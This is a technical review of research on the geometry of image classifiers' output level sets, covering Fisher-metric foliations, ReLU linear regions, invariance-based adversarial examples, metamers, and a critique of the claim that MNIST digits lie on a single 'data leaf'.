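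They tried this on a convolutional ReLU network with 98% accuracy on MNIST. After 1,000 steps from an image of a 0, the network still gave the digit 0 a probability of 99.78114%, the same as at the start. With the same settings, 1,000 steps along sensitive directions turned an image that the network classified as a 4 with 99.7% probability into one it classified as a 9 with about 70% probability. Random steps would have been a better comparison, because on average only 9/784 of a random direction's squared length lies in the sensitive subspace, so they might also have changed the output very little.

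Their treatment of region boundaries differs from the argument about creases. They hold that an equivalence class never crosses from one linear region into the next, because the pulled-back metric jumps at the boundary, and one version of their method stops when it detects a jump. This is right for the output of a single ReLU layer, where some unit changes from zero to positive across the boundary, so the output differs on the two sides. But later layers can cancel the difference, as in the network ReLU(x) + y. A jump in the metric indicates that the kernel has changed, but the output may stay the same. For MNIST they used the version without the stopping rule, which can cross boundaries.

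### Same output, different meaning

The dimension of a level set doesn't determine what kinds of image it contains. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) compares the classifier with an oracle, a source of correct labels such as a person. A change to an image is semantic if it changes the oracle's label and nuisance if it doesn't. Ideally, all changes along a level set would be nuisance changes, such as moving the object slightly. An invariance-based adversarial example is an input with the same output as x but a different correct label.

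To find such inputs, Jacobsen and colleagues built a network that can run backwards. It converts an image of d numbers into another list of d numbers without losing information. The first C numbers are the logits, and the classifier ignores the rest. Combining one image's logits with another image's ignored numbers and running the network in reverse therefore produces an image with exactly the first image's logits. On ImageNet, the results looked like the second image but had all 1,000 of the first image's probabilities. The network was a competitive classifier for its time, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 24.7% for the widely used ResNet-50. They got similar results, with approximately equal logits, by running a gradient search on ResNet-152, an ordinary network that can't run backwards.

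Jacobsen and colleagues ran one test that does not depend on human judgement. The data lay on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10, and the task was to tell which sphere a point was on. A reversible network reached 100% accuracy, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the prediction. They blame the standard training objective, which rewards a network for getting the label right but not for using all the evidence about it.

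Other members of a level set are unrecognisable to people. A model metamer is an artificial input optimised to produce the same internal activations as a given natural input at a chosen layer of a network. If the activations match at a late layer, the outputs must match too. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises the main study, which Feather and colleagues published in 2023. They generated metamers from over a dozen vision networks and asked people to sort them into 16 classes. People could recognise some of the early-layer metamers, but those from deep layers looked like noise, and accuracy fell to near chance (about 6%). Two speech networks gave a similar result on a task with 793 words. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from perturbed images, improved human recognition the most, but people still recognised the metamers less well than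 the networks did.

*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirms that late-layer metamers of single networks are unrecognisable, and finds that optimising a metamer for several networks at once makes it more recognisable. The paper measures recognisability by whether the metamer and the original get the same classification, so the result isn't direct evidence about people. The improvement suggests that many of the odd images on a level set are peculiar to one network. A much lower dimension for the level set the networks share can't explain it, because matching the probabilities of five digit classifiers takes at most 45 independent equations, which normally leaves at least 739 of the 784 dimensions.

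Both kinds of image come from moving along level sets, so both are off-leaf in the model-based sense. But their positions relative to the data manifold are very different. Jacobsen and colleagues describe their ImageNet examples as visually close to natural images, while the deep-layer metamers look like noise and so are presumably far off the data manifold. A constant output therefore doesn't show whether a perturbation has left the data manifold.

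Such images could still be disconnected from the image whose output they share. Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, looked for paths between them. Their method moves from a source image toward a target image of another class. At each step, it removes the component of the movement along the loss gradient, so that the source class's probability stays constant to first order. It then makes a small correction to offset any loss of confidence.

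One experiment with ResNet-50 started from an image of a goose and moved towards one of a Scottish terrier. The network was highly confident of "goose" at every image along the path, although the last one was plainly a dog. The same procedure was repeated for all 20 ordered pairs of five images, with both a normally trained and an adversarially trained network. The final images were almost indistinguishable from their targets, apart from occasional traces of the source in the adversarially trained case. Confidence in the source class also stayed high along the straight line from each source to each of its final images, so the lines from each source form a star.

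These paths don't strictly stay on a level set, because only the source class's probability has to stay high. The other 999 probabilities may vary, though only slightly when the source class has nearly all the probability. The result shows that confident regions are connected, but not whether exact level sets are.

Confidence falls quickly if the line continues even slightly past the final image. That image is very different from the goose, but the network still classifies it as one. It is also an ordinary adversarial perturbation of the terrier photograph, since a small change to that photograph is enough to make the network classify it as a goose. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that the two kinds of error can produce the same image and differ only in the starting point.

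Training a network to ignore small perturbations can therefore go too far. Balasubramanian and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Tramèr and colleagues on an MNIST classifier with a certified accuracy of 87%. This means that, for 87% of test images, the network provably gives the correct label and keeps it when each pixel changes by any amount up to 0.4 of the brightness range. Tramèr and colleagues found changes within that limit that altered which digit people saw, and the network's agreement with people fell to 60%. The proof guarantees that the label stays the same, but that label is correct only if the image still shows the same digit.

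## When the sensitive directions fit together into submanifolds

Wherever the rank of G(x) is constant, the kernel directions form the tangent spaces of the level sets. The sensitive directions, which are perpendicular to the level sets, don't always fit together into submanifolds in this way. With three or more classes, the space D_x that they span usually has dimension two or more, and there may be no submanifold whose tangent space at each point x is D_x.

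### Two directions in either order

A classifier on R^3 with logits (x + yz, y, 0) has no such surface. The gradients of the first two logits are (1, z, y) and (0, 1, 0), and the third is zero. Subtracting z times the second gradient from the first gives (1, 0, y). The sensitive subspace at (x, y, z) is therefore the plane spanned by (1, 0, y) and (0, 1, 0).

A horizontal path is one that moves only along the sensitive subspace at every point. Here are two horizontal paths from the origin, each made of two steps of size 0.1:

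- Move along (0, 1, 0) first, to (0, 0.1, 0). The other direction is (1, 0, 0.1) there, so the second step ends at (0.1, 0.1, 0.01).
- Move along the other direction first. At the origin it is (1, 0, 0), so the first step ends at (0.1, 0, 0). A step along (0, 1, 0) then ends at (0.1, 0.1, 0).

The first endpoint is directly above the second. If some surface through the origin were tangent to the sensitive planes, both paths would stay on it, so it would contain both endpoints. But its tangent plane at the origin would be the xy-plane, so near the origin the surface could have only one height above each point of that plane. Smaller steps don't remove this contradiction, because steps of size ε leave a gap of ε² between the endpoints.

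The Lie bracket measures this gap. For two vector fields X and Y with Jacobians J_X and J_Y, it is the vector field

[X, Y] = J_Y X − J_X Y.

Moving for a short time ε along X and then along Y, rather than in the opposite order, shifts the endpoint by ε²[X, Y], up to third-order terms. In the example, X = (0, 1, 0) and Y = (1, 0, y) give [X, Y] = (0, 0, 1), which is not in the sensitive plane.

### Frobenius's theorem

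A subspace assignment is involutive if the bracket of any two vector fields in it is also in it. By Frobenius's theorem, a smooth assignment of subspaces of constant dimension has a leaf through every point exactly when it is involutive. If there is a leaf, following two of the fields in either order ends on it, so the gap between the two endpoints can't point off the leaf. The converse is useful because brackets can be computed from derivatives at a single point, which is easier than finding a leaf directly.

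Lavau (2017), in *A short guide through integration theorems of generalized distributions*, traces the result to Feodor Deahna, whose 1840 publication attracted little interest. Frobenius restated it algebraically in 1877, and Élie Cartan named it after Frobenius in 1922.

Grementieri and Fioresi illustrate the theorem with concentric spheres. The fields (y, −x, 0) and (z, 0, −x) are perpendicular to the radius (x, y, z), so they are tangent to the spheres. Their bracket, (0, z, −y), is also perpendicular to the radius.

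### The argument for ReLU networks

Grementieri and Fioresi write that it is not reasonable to expect involutivity from a general classifier. They prove it for ReLU networks, from four premises:

1. The probabilities are the softmax of the logits.
2. The second derivatives of the logits are zero wherever they exist. This is true of ReLU networks because the logits are affine in pieces. Tron and colleagues point out that any piecewise linear activation function will do.
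3. The point x is not on a boundary between linear regions.
4. The rank of G is constant near x.

The proof computes the brackets of the gradients g_i of log p_i, which span D_x. Each g_i is a logit gradient a_i minus the probability-weighted mean ā. Near x the a_i are constant, so g_i changes only because ā does, and ā is the same for every class. All C log-probabilities therefore have the same matrix of second derivatives. Its probability-weighted average over the classes is −G(x), as in the derivation of the KL formula, so the matrix itself must be −G(x). The bracket is then

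[g_i, g_j] = −G(x) g_i + G(x) g_j = G(x)(g_j − g_i).

Multiplying any vector by G(x) gives a vector in D_x, the image of G(x). The assignment is therefore involutive, and Frobenius's theorem provides a leaf near x. Grementieri and Fioresi's calculation is longer because they expand the second derivatives as a sum over the classes.

There is a shorter argument that doesn't need Frobenius's theorem. Subtracting the plain average of the logit gradients instead of ā gives the same D_x. Novelli and colleagues therefore use the constant matrix B that subtracts the average from a list of C numbers, and obtain

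D_x = image of J_sᵀ B.

Inside a linear region, J_s is the constant matrix V, so D_x is the same subspace at every point. The leaf through x is the set of points in the region that differ from x by a vector in this subspace. It is flat, has dimension at most C − 1, and is parallel to every other leaf in the region.

The shorter argument also makes the fourth premise unnecessary, since a constant matrix has constant rank. Grementieri and Fioresi used a partly trained network to satisfy that premise, but a fully trained network also has leaves inside its linear regions.

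The argument does not carry over from pixels to weights. Grementieri and Fioresi report that, in experiments, the corresponding subspaces of weight space, defined with the ordinary Fisher matrix, are not involutive. A likely reason is that the weights of successive layers multiply each other, so the logits are not affine in the weights even when no unit switches on or off.

The leaves are flat as sets of images, but not when distances along them are measured with G(x). Tron and colleagues derive formulas for the curvature of a leaf in this metric. For a leaf of the full dimension C − 1, the curvature is the same for every network. The classifier maps a small part of such a leaf one-to-one onto part of the simplex of predictions, and G(x) is the Fisher metric pulled back by that map, so the two parts have the same geometry. In the coordinates q_i = 2√p_i, the Fisher metric's squared length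 becomes the Euclidean one, dq_1² + ... + dq_C², and the simplex becomes part of a sphere of radius 2. The curvature is therefore 1/4 everywhere when there are three or more classes. Only the curvature of lower-dimensional leaves could be used to learn about the network.

### Testing smooth networks

Tron and Fioresi tested involutivity numerically on MNIST networks with ReLU, GELU and sigmoid activations. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU that multiplies t by the probability that a standard normal variable is below t, and the sigmoid is 1/(1 + exp(−t)). They drew 100 points at random from the cube of images with pixel brightness between 0 and 1. At each point, they computed the dimension of D_x and the dimension of the space spanned by D_x together with the brackets of the g_i.

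| Activation function | Mean dimension of D_x | Mean dimension with brackets added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 9 | 9 |
| GELU | 9 | 44.84 |
| Sigmoid | 9 | 45 |

The highest possible value in the last column is 45, because nine independent vector fields form 36 pairs, and the bracket of each pair can add at most one dimension to the original nine. The tenth gradient is a combination of the others, so its brackets add nothing. The sigmoid network reached the maximum at every point. The GELU network fell short by a total of 16 dimensions over the 100 points, so it reached the maximum at 84 or more of them.

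The ReLU result was predictable, because a random point lies inside a linear region with probability 1. It is still a useful check on the computation, since rounding errors large enough to create spurious dimensions would probably have raised this figure above 9 too.

The two smooth networks therefore have no leaves tangent to D_x around the points where the brackets add dimensions. Those points are images of static, but the conclusion extends to digits because GELU, the sigmoid, convolutions and average pooling are all analytic, meaning that they equal a convergent power series near every point. The dimension is 45 wherever a certain determinant is nonzero. This determinant is also analytic, and since it is nonzero at one of the static images, it is zero only on a set of zero volume. There are therefore points arbitrarily close to every digit where the brackets leave D_x, so no neighbourhood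 of a digit divides into leaves.

With two classes, smooth networks do have leaves, because D_x is at most a line. Tron and Fioresi plot them for a GELU network and a ReLU network trained on XOR. In both plots the leaves are curves, with a singular point in the middle where the rank drops.

Horizontal paths exist whether or not there are leaves. According to Lavau, the points reachable from x by moving along a family of smooth vector fields always form a submanifold, called an orbit. Its tangent space contains those fields and their brackets. In the sigmoid network, the orbits through the tested points therefore have at least 45 dimensions, five times as many as D_x.

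Tron and Fioresi computed only the first round of brackets, and brackets of brackets may add many more directions. If repeated brackets eventually give all 784 directions at every point, a theorem proved independently by Chow and Rashevskii in the late 1930s implies that a horizontal path joins any two images. The theorem also applies to the classifier with logits (x + yz, y, 0), because one bracket supplies the missing third direction at every point. Tron and Fioresi suggest that sub-Riemannian geometry, which studies spaces where only some directions of travel are allowed, describes smooth networks better than a foliation does.

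### Crossing from one region to the next

Grementieri and Fioresi draw a global conclusion from their local theorem: that R^n is a disjoint union of submanifolds of dimension C − 1. The theorem covers only points inside linear regions, and leaves in neighbouring regions may not join up. A classifier on R^3 with logits

(x + ReLU(x + y + z), y, 0)

shows what can go wrong. It has two linear regions, and the plane x + y + z = 0 is the boundary between them.

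Where x + y + z is negative, the ReLU is inactive and the logits are (x, y, 0). The sensitive directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so the leaves are the parts of the planes z = constant in this region. Where x + y + z is positive, the first logit is 2x + y + z, with gradient (2, 1, 1). The vectors (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) then span the sensitive subspace, and the leaves are parts of the planes x − 2z = constant.

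The leaf z = 0 of the inactive region meets the boundary in the line of points (t, −t, 0). At each point x − 2z = t, so each point is on the edge of a different leaf of the active region. A horizontal path that starts on the leaf z = 0 can cross the boundary at any value of t, and so enter any leaf of the active region. Horizontal paths from a single starting point on z = 0 therefore reach every point of the active region, which is three-dimensional, although D_x has only two dimensions.

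They can also return to the inactive region on a different leaf. The path below does so in four straight steps:

| Point | x + y + z | Logits | Direction of the next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, −2, 0) | −2 | (0, −2, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (2, 0, 1) |
| (2, 0, 1) | 3 | (5, 0, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| (2, −4, 1) | −1 | (2, −4, 0) | (−1, 1, 0) |
| (0, −2, 1) | −1 | (0, −2, 0) | (end of the path) |

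The third step crosses the boundary at (2, −3, 1), and its direction is sensitive on both sides. Every step is horizontal, but the path moves from (0, −2, 0) to (0, −2, 1), a displacement along the kernel direction of the inactive region. The logits are the same at both ends. With suitable crossing points, a horizontal path can connect any two points of R^3.

Level sets usually join at a boundary because the output is continuous there, but leaves join only in special cases. One is when there are two classes. Each leaf is then a line inside a region, so it usually meets the boundary at a single point and continues as one line on the other side. With more classes, leaves of equal dimension continue straight across if the subspace D_x is the same on both sides. They can also meet along a crease, but only if both subspaces contain the same directions parallel to the boundary.

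The number of extra dimensions follows from the rank-one formula V_2 − V_1 = u νᵀ, where ν is the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Crossing the boundary changes each logit gradient only by a multiple of ν. If D_x has nine dimensions on the first side, then D_x and ν together span at most ten dimensions, and this span contains the sensitive subspaces of both sides. Horizontal paths that start on one leaf of a digit classifier and cross a single boundary normally fill a ten-dimensional set. Each further boundary with a new perpendicular direction can add another dimension, up to 784.

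Boundaries and smooth activation functions cause the same problem. If a smooth function σ replaces the ReLU in the example, the bracket of (0, 1, 0) with the gradient of the first logit is σ″(x + y + z) times (1, 1, 1). This vector is outside the sensitive plane wherever σ″ is not zero, which for GELU is everywhere except where x + y + z = ±√2. For ReLU, σ″ is zero everywhere except at the boundary, where it doesn't exist. The test of involutivity at random points can't detect the problem at the boundary, because random points are almost never on one.

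### Leaves of different dimensions

The dimension of the sensitive subspace can also change from one region to the next. Frobenius's theorem then doesn't apply to the whole input space, but a foliation may still exist. Lavau calls a foliation regular if all its leaves have the same dimension, and singular otherwise. For example, the origin and the spheres centered on it form a singular foliation of R^3, because the origin is a leaf of dimension zero and the spheres are leaves of dimension two.

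Involutivity is no longer enough in the singular case. Lavau's example assigns each point of the plane a subspace, which contains only the x direction on one side of a line and all directions on the other. A ReLU classifier on R^2 with logits (x, ReLU(x + y), 0) does the same. Only x affects the output where x + y is negative, so only the x direction is sensitive there, while every direction is sensitive where x + y is positive.

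Suppose that the boundary points get the x direction as well. The assignment is then smooth and involutive, but no leaf passes through a boundary point. Such a leaf would have to be a curve along the x direction, and it would enter the region where leaves have two dimensions.

Around 1973, Peter Stefan and Héctor Sussmann independently found the condition for leaves to exist. It uses a family of smooth vector fields that spans the assigned subspace at every point. The assignment has leaves exactly when moving along any of these fields carries the subspace at the starting point into the subspace at the end point. The example fails this condition because moving in the negative x direction across the boundary carries a two-dimensional subspace to a point where the assigned subspace has only one dimension. Lavau recounts that several simpler conditions, which used only brackets, proved insufficient.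 Tadashi Nagano had shown in 1966 that involutivity is enough if the vector fields are analytic, but those of a ReLU network usually are not.

Tron and Fioresi prove that the points where the rank changes form a set of measure zero (one with no volume). The softmax factor P − p pᵀ has the same kernel at every input, so the rank can change only where J_s does. J_s is a product of the weight matrices and of diagonal matrices that contain a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each inactive one, so it changes only where some unit's input is exactly zero. Within each part of input space where that unit's input is an affine function of the image, the points where it is zero form a flat piece of dimension n − 1, unless it is zero throughout. Tron and Fioresi dismiss this exception because it requires one exact value of the unit's bias (the constant added to its input), which training produces with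 probability zero. The rank can therefore change only on a finite number of flat pieces, which together have no volume and also contain every point where D_x changes direction.

Almost every image therefore has a leaf passing through it. But a set without volume can still separate a space, as the plane x + y + z = 0 separates R^3. The rank is 2 on both sides of that plane, yet the leaves on the two sides don't join. The theorem supports the existence of local leaves, but not the claim that two distant images lie on the same one.

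### Making the assignment smooth

The Stefan–Sussmann theorem requires a smooth assignment of subspaces, which means that every vector in an assigned subspace must be the value of some smooth vector field whose vectors all lie in the assigned subspaces. Novelli and colleagues proved that the sensitive subspaces of a ReLU network are not smooth for all weights outside a closed set of measure zero, except in the case where D_x is the same subspace at every input.

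The result is less obvious than it looks, because vector fields that jump can still span a smooth assignment of subspaces. One of the paper's examples is the field on the plane that is zero for x ≤ 0 and (1, 0) for x > 0. It jumps at x = 0, but multiplying it by exp(−1/x²) makes it smooth without changing the subspace at any point. Multiplying by a function can't do this for the field that is (1, 0) for x ≤ 0 and (1, 1) for x > 0, because its direction changes abruptly at x = 0.

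The proof uses a point on the boundary where a single unit switches. Novelli and colleagues count the unit as active there, so the point has the active side's sensitive subspace. If the sensitive subspace varied smoothly from point to point, each vector in it at the boundary point would extend to a continuous vector field whose values on the inactive side all lie in that side's fixed subspace. By continuity, the original vector would lie there too, so the inactive side's subspace would contain the active side's.

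If the two subspaces differ, the inactive side must have the higher rank. But switching the unit off has the same effect as setting some of the weights to zero, which can't raise the rank for generic weights. In the two-region example, the two sensitive planes are different, so neither contains the other.

Novelli and colleagues repair the assignment by setting it to the zero subspace at every boundary point. They multiply the logit gradients by factors exp(−1/f²), one for each boundary, where f is zero on that boundary. The resulting fields are smooth and shrink to zero so quickly near a boundary that a point moving along them cannot reach it in finite time. Inside a region, the fields span involutive subspaces of constant dimension. On a boundary, their flows carry the zero subspace to itself. Stefan and Sussmann's condition therefore holds everywhere, and the repaired assignment gives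 a singular foliation of the whole input space.

The change greatly affects the leaves. Each boundary point becomes a leaf by itself, and every other leaf is confined to one linear region, so no leaf crosses a boundary. Novelli and colleagues still call the change immaterial from a machine learning perspective, since it affects only a set of measure zero.

A milder repair isn't always available. In the two-region example, smoothness requires the subspace at a boundary point to lie in both sensitive planes, which share only the y direction. That direction crosses the boundary into regions where leaves are two-dimensional, so only the zero subspace gives a foliation. With more classes, the two sides may share sensitive directions parallel to the boundary. Boundary points could keep those directions, but the leaves through these points would still run along the boundary, not across it.

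In the repaired foliation, two images are on the same leaf only if they lie in the same linear region and their difference is a sensitive direction there. Grementieri and Fioresi use horizontal paths as evidence that all the data lie on one leaf, but these paths can cross boundaries between linear regions, so two images joined by one are not necessarily on the same leaf.

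## Whether the training data lie on one leaf

Grementieri and Fioresi claim that all valid images lie on a single leaf, the data leaf, and that images get noisier on leaves farther from it. They acknowledge that their theorem does not determine which images share a leaf, so the claim depends on experiments. The data leaf also contains ambiguous shapes halfway between digits, so they don't equate it with the set of images that people find meaningful. If they are right, one could clean a noisy image by projecting it onto the data leaf, or reject inputs that are too far from it.

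### The path experiments

The experiments use the partly trained MNIST network, for which they expected G(x) to have constant rank. In the first experiment, they moved off a test image's leaf by fixing a random direction and projecting it onto the kernel of G(x) at the current image before each step. Noise gradually covered the digit until it was unrecognisable, but the network still gave the original class a high probability. They conjectured that all images on a leaf are equally noisy, in which case all clean images could lie on the same leaf.

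They then looked for horizontal paths between pairs of images. To move from a source image towards a target t, their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compute the Jacobian of log p at the current image x.
2. Project the difference t − x onto D_x, the span of the Jacobian's rows. Call the result v.
3. Move x a distance of 0.1 in the direction of v.

For the pairs of test digits they show, the path reached its target within 5,000 steps. Along the way it passed through ambiguous shapes for which the network gave no class a high probability. The paths looked very different from interpolations, in which one image fades into the other. The algorithm also reached mirrored digits that resemble the letters E and P, in one case through a 5. In the journal version, Grementieri and Fioresi write that any two MNIST images "appear to be connected", but they illustrate this with a few pairs and give no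 success rate.

Grementieri and Fioresi started paths from noisy images, which they made by moving off the leaf as in the first experiment. None of the paths they show reached a clean digit in 10,000 steps. The noise pattern stopped changing after about 5,000 steps, and the paths ended at noisy copies of their targets. Grementieri and Fioresi conclude that clean images lie on one leaf and noisy images on others.

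An appendix repeats the path search on CIFAR-10 with a larger convolutional network. It describes the resulting paths as hard to interpret and very similar to interpolations.

### How long the paths are

A path of 5,000 steps is 500 units long. How this compares with the straight-line distance between two digits depends on the scale of the pixels. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, no two images can be more than √784 = 28 units apart, and MNIST digits are usually much closer. Their pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.3081, according to *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019), so the root-mean-square distance between two random digits is at most 0.3081 × √(2 × 784), or about 12. Many MNIST programs first divide the pixels by this standard deviation, which raises the figure to about 40. The longest paths are about 13 to 41 times as long as a typical straight line between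 digits, depending on which scale Grementieri and Fioresi used.

Inside a linear region the leaf is flat, so if both images were on the same leaf of one region, the algorithm would follow the straight line between them. The extra length means the sensitive subspace turned many times along the path. A tightly folded nine-dimensional surface could cause that, but so could a set of subspaces that don't fit together into any surface.

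For comparison, an algorithm could ignore the classifier and project t − x onto a new random nine-dimensional subspace at every step. The projection would keep on average 9/784 of the squared length of t − x, or about a tenth of its length, so each step of 0.1 would bring the image about 0.01 closer to the target. The algorithm would need roughly 1,100 steps to cover 12 units and 3,700 to cover 40, and it would get within about half a unit of any target. Reaching a clean digit is therefore weak evidence for a common leaf, because this algorithm would also succeed within the 5,000 steps that Grementieri and Fioresi report, even though its subspaces have no leaves.

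If the subspaces were random, the path would be a slightly grainy interpolation, because the projection of t − x, averaged over many random subspaces, points straight at the target. The CIFAR-10 result resembles this, so it is not evidence of a data leaf. The MNIST paths differ from interpolations, so the sensitive subspaces there can't be behaving like random ones.

### How many linear regions the data occupy

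Even a perfectly horizontal path can change leaves at the boundary of a linear region, as in the two-region classifier on R^3. How much this matters for MNIST depends on how many of these boundaries separate the digits.

Counting all the regions of a network is impractical. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) notes that the maximum number typically grows exponentially with the input dimension and the number of layers. Stargalla and colleagues proved that, under four of their six definitions of a region, even estimating the actual number very roughly is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, so there is probably no efficient method. Counting only the regions that contain data is much easier, since it just requires recording which units are active for each image.

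*Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* examined a network with four hidden layers of 300 units and 98% accuracy. Each of the 10,000 MNIST test images was in a different linear region, with its own Jacobian. With pixel brightness scaled from 0 to 1, the median distance from an image to the nearest region boundary was 0.0006, and the largest was 0.0091.

The paper also describes a training method that enlarges the regions. At the same accuracy, it raised the median distance to 0.0092, but the images still occupied 9,986 regions. A stronger setting lowered accuracy by one percentage point and reduced the number of occupied regions to 8,523. Some of those regions contained images of different digits that look alike, such as a 1 and a 7.

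Other architectures give similar results. In *Neural networks behave as hash encoders*, He, Lei and colleagues (2021) measured a redundancy ratio, (n − m)/n, where n is the number of images and m is the number of regions they occupy. The ratio was almost zero for several convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so nearly every image had its own region. Very narrow networks were the exception. With a single, very small hidden layer, the ratio on MNIST was close to 1, so nearly all the images shared regions with others.

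These counts contradict the data-leaf claim if "leaf" means a leaf of the repaired foliation of Novelli and colleagues, whose leaves never cross a boundary. In the network with 10,000 occupied regions, every test image would then lie on its own leaf. Without the repair, leaves in neighbouring regions usually don't join, so there is no global nine-dimensional leaf for the images to share.

Horizontal paths cross boundaries, and 775 suitable crossings are enough to raise the dimension of the set they reach from nine to 784. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training digit, and found that the count stayed close to the number of units throughout training. They tested only fully connected networks, whereas the network of Grementieri and Fioresi has about 58,600 ReLU units, nearly all in convolutional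 layers. But even if the count here were only a fiftieth of the number of units, a straight line would cross more than a thousand regions, and the paths are many times longer than the lines between digits. The paths may therefore succeed because they can reach a set of very high dimension.

Another difficulty is that several of the estimates for MNIST suggest the digits form a manifold of more than nine dimensions, which a nine-dimensional leaf couldn't contain.

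A classifier can have many regions without having learned where the data lie. He and colleagues found that the redundancy ratio on MNIST was also almost zero before training. Random inputs did differ from digits, with more than 80% of them redundant in small networks trained on MNIST. But they drew the random inputs from a ball of radius 1, in which two points are typically 1.4 units apart. The digits are much further apart, so more boundaries separate them.

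Hanin and Rolnick made a fairer comparison, using random points with the same mean and variance as MNIST at each pixel. The distance to the nearest boundary was between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. Results were similar for real training and test images.

### Steps that leave the leaf

The paths are only approximately horizontal. The algorithm computes D_x at the start of each step and then moves a distance of 0.1 in a straight line. In the network with 1,200 units, this step is over 150 times the median distance to the nearest boundary, and it would still be about 50 times that distance if the pixels were rescaled. A step therefore probably passes through several regions while following the sensitive subspace of only the first, although the ratio does not give the number of crossings because the nearest boundary is usually not straight ahead.

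Standard methods for optimisation on a manifold move the point back onto the manifold after each step, which is called retraction. Grementieri and Fioresi had no formula for the leaves, so they could not do this and relied on small steps instead.

The accumulated error could be large. Suppose each step points about six degrees out of the sensitive subspace, so that a tenth of its length, 0.01 units, is error. Over 5,000 steps, the errors would add up to about 0.7 units if their directions were random. If they all pointed the same way, they would add up to 50 units, more than the straight-line distance between most digits. Repeating the search with steps of 0.01 and 0.001 would show whether the paths depend on such errors. Smaller steps would not remove the problem of boundaries, since an exactly horizontal path can cross them too.

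### Why noise might persist

The failures from noisy images are more informative than the successes. An algorithm using random subspaces would remove noise as easily as it changes one digit into another, and it could cover about 100 units in 10,000 steps. The real algorithm changed the digit but kept the noise, so the directions it used must have been nearly perpendicular to the noise pattern. This regularity is what one would expect if each noise pattern had its own displaced copy of the data leaf.

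The pattern in all the MNIST results would also occur without any low-dimensional leaf. Suppose a digit classifier ignores the four corner pixels. Its sensitive subspaces never include those pixels, so no horizontal path can change them. Suppose also that the paths can change the other 780 pixels freely, so that each reachable set has 780 dimensions. Then any two digits with black corners are connected, and so are mirrored digits and pictures of shoes with black corners. A path from a digit with grey corners towards one with black corners ends at a copy of the target with grey corners.

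One could distinguish the two explanations by collecting the sensitive subspaces along many paths and computing the dimension of their combined span. A span of about nine dimensions would be evidence for a nearly flat data leaf. A span of several hundred would be consistent with a much larger reachable set, but also with a strongly curved leaf. Another test would be to try to reach clean pictures of clothes or furniture, since the letter-like targets are still mirrored digits.

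Failure to reach the target also doesn't prove that no horizontal path exists. The algorithm is greedy. Each step reduces the distance to the target as fast as the subspace allows, so the algorithm can't follow a path that temporarily moves away from the target. It stalls wherever t − x is perpendicular to D_x.

This can happen even when both points are on the same leaf. The curves y = 2x² + c are the leaves of a foliation of the plane. The points (−1, 2) and (1, 2) are on opposite arms of the curve with c = 0, so a path between them along the leaf has to go down one arm and up the other. The greedy algorithm starts down the left arm but stalls near (−0.85, 1.46), because going further down would take it away from the target. With 784 dimensions and changing subspaces, it is hard to know how common such stalls are. Grementieri and Fioresi describe the failed connections as impossible, but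 their search cannot establish this.

### Eigenvalues on other datasets

Tron and Fioresi took a different approach to the link between data and leaves. They didn't look for paths, but asked whether the eigenvalues of G(x) distinguish the data a network has learned from other inputs. They trained a similar convolutional network on MNIST to 98% accuracy and computed the eigenvalues at 10,000 points from each of six datasets:

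- MNIST itself.
- Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothes.
- KMNIST, which contains handwritten Japanese characters.
- Letters, a set of handwritten Latin letters.
- Grey CIFAR, made by cropping CIFAR-10 photographs to 28 by 28 pixels and removing the colour.
- Noise, with every pixel drawn at random.

In a second experiment, they retrained only the last layer on each of the four other datasets of real images. The table shows, as logarithms, the median of the largest eigenvalue and of the ninth, which is the smallest that can differ from zero. This report adds the difference between them.

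| Dataset | Largest eigenvalue (log) | Ninth eigenvalue (log) | Difference | Accuracy after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | −3.10 | −13.40 | 10.30 | 98% (original network) |
| Letters | 0.09 | −12.56 | 12.65 | 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.57 | −11.54 | 12.11 | 81% |
| KMNIST | 0.34 | −11.17 | 11.51 | 75% |
| Grey CIFAR | 0.67 | −9.34 | 10.01 | 33% |
| Noise | 1.17 | −6.66 | 7.83 | not applicable |

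The eigenvalues are lowest on MNIST and highest on noise. Tron and Fioresi repeated the measurement on a network with random weights and concluded that the pattern appears during training. This control makes it unlikely that the pattern comes only from the brightness or contrast of the images. So G(x) contains information about the training data.

Tron and Fioresi attribute the low eigenvalues on MNIST to nearby drops in rank, but confidence alone could explain them, as in the three-class example. With ten classes, the ninth-largest eigenvalue of the softmax factor P − p pᵀ lies between the two smallest probabilities. When the network classifies a digit with high confidence, the least likely classes have tiny probabilities, about 10⁻¹³ if their logits are 30 below the top one. The ninth-largest eigenvalue of G(x) is then tiny too, unless the logits change extremely steeply with x.

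Near a point where the rank drops from nine to eight, the ninth eigenvalue should be small even relative to the largest. In the table, the logarithms of these two eigenvalues differ by 10.30 on MNIST, which is less than on Letters, Fashion-MNIST or KMNIST. The largest eigenvalue stands out most on MNIST, where its logarithm is more than three units lower than on any other dataset. These figures are only medians, and the probabilities also affect the difference, but the comparison gives no sign that the digits are especially close to a drop in rank. High confidence on familiar images is the simpler explanation.

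The retraining results are suggestive at best. The three datasets with low eigenvalues reached between 75% and 81% accuracy, while grey CIFAR, whose eigenvalues are higher, reached only 33%. But for almost any network, small grey photographs are harder to classify than clothes or letters. Letters also has 26 classes and the others have ten, so its 80% is not directly comparable with the 81% for Fashion-MNIST. Separating similarity from difficulty would require comparing each result with the accuracy of a network trained on that dataset from the start, or of one whose fixed layers had random weights.

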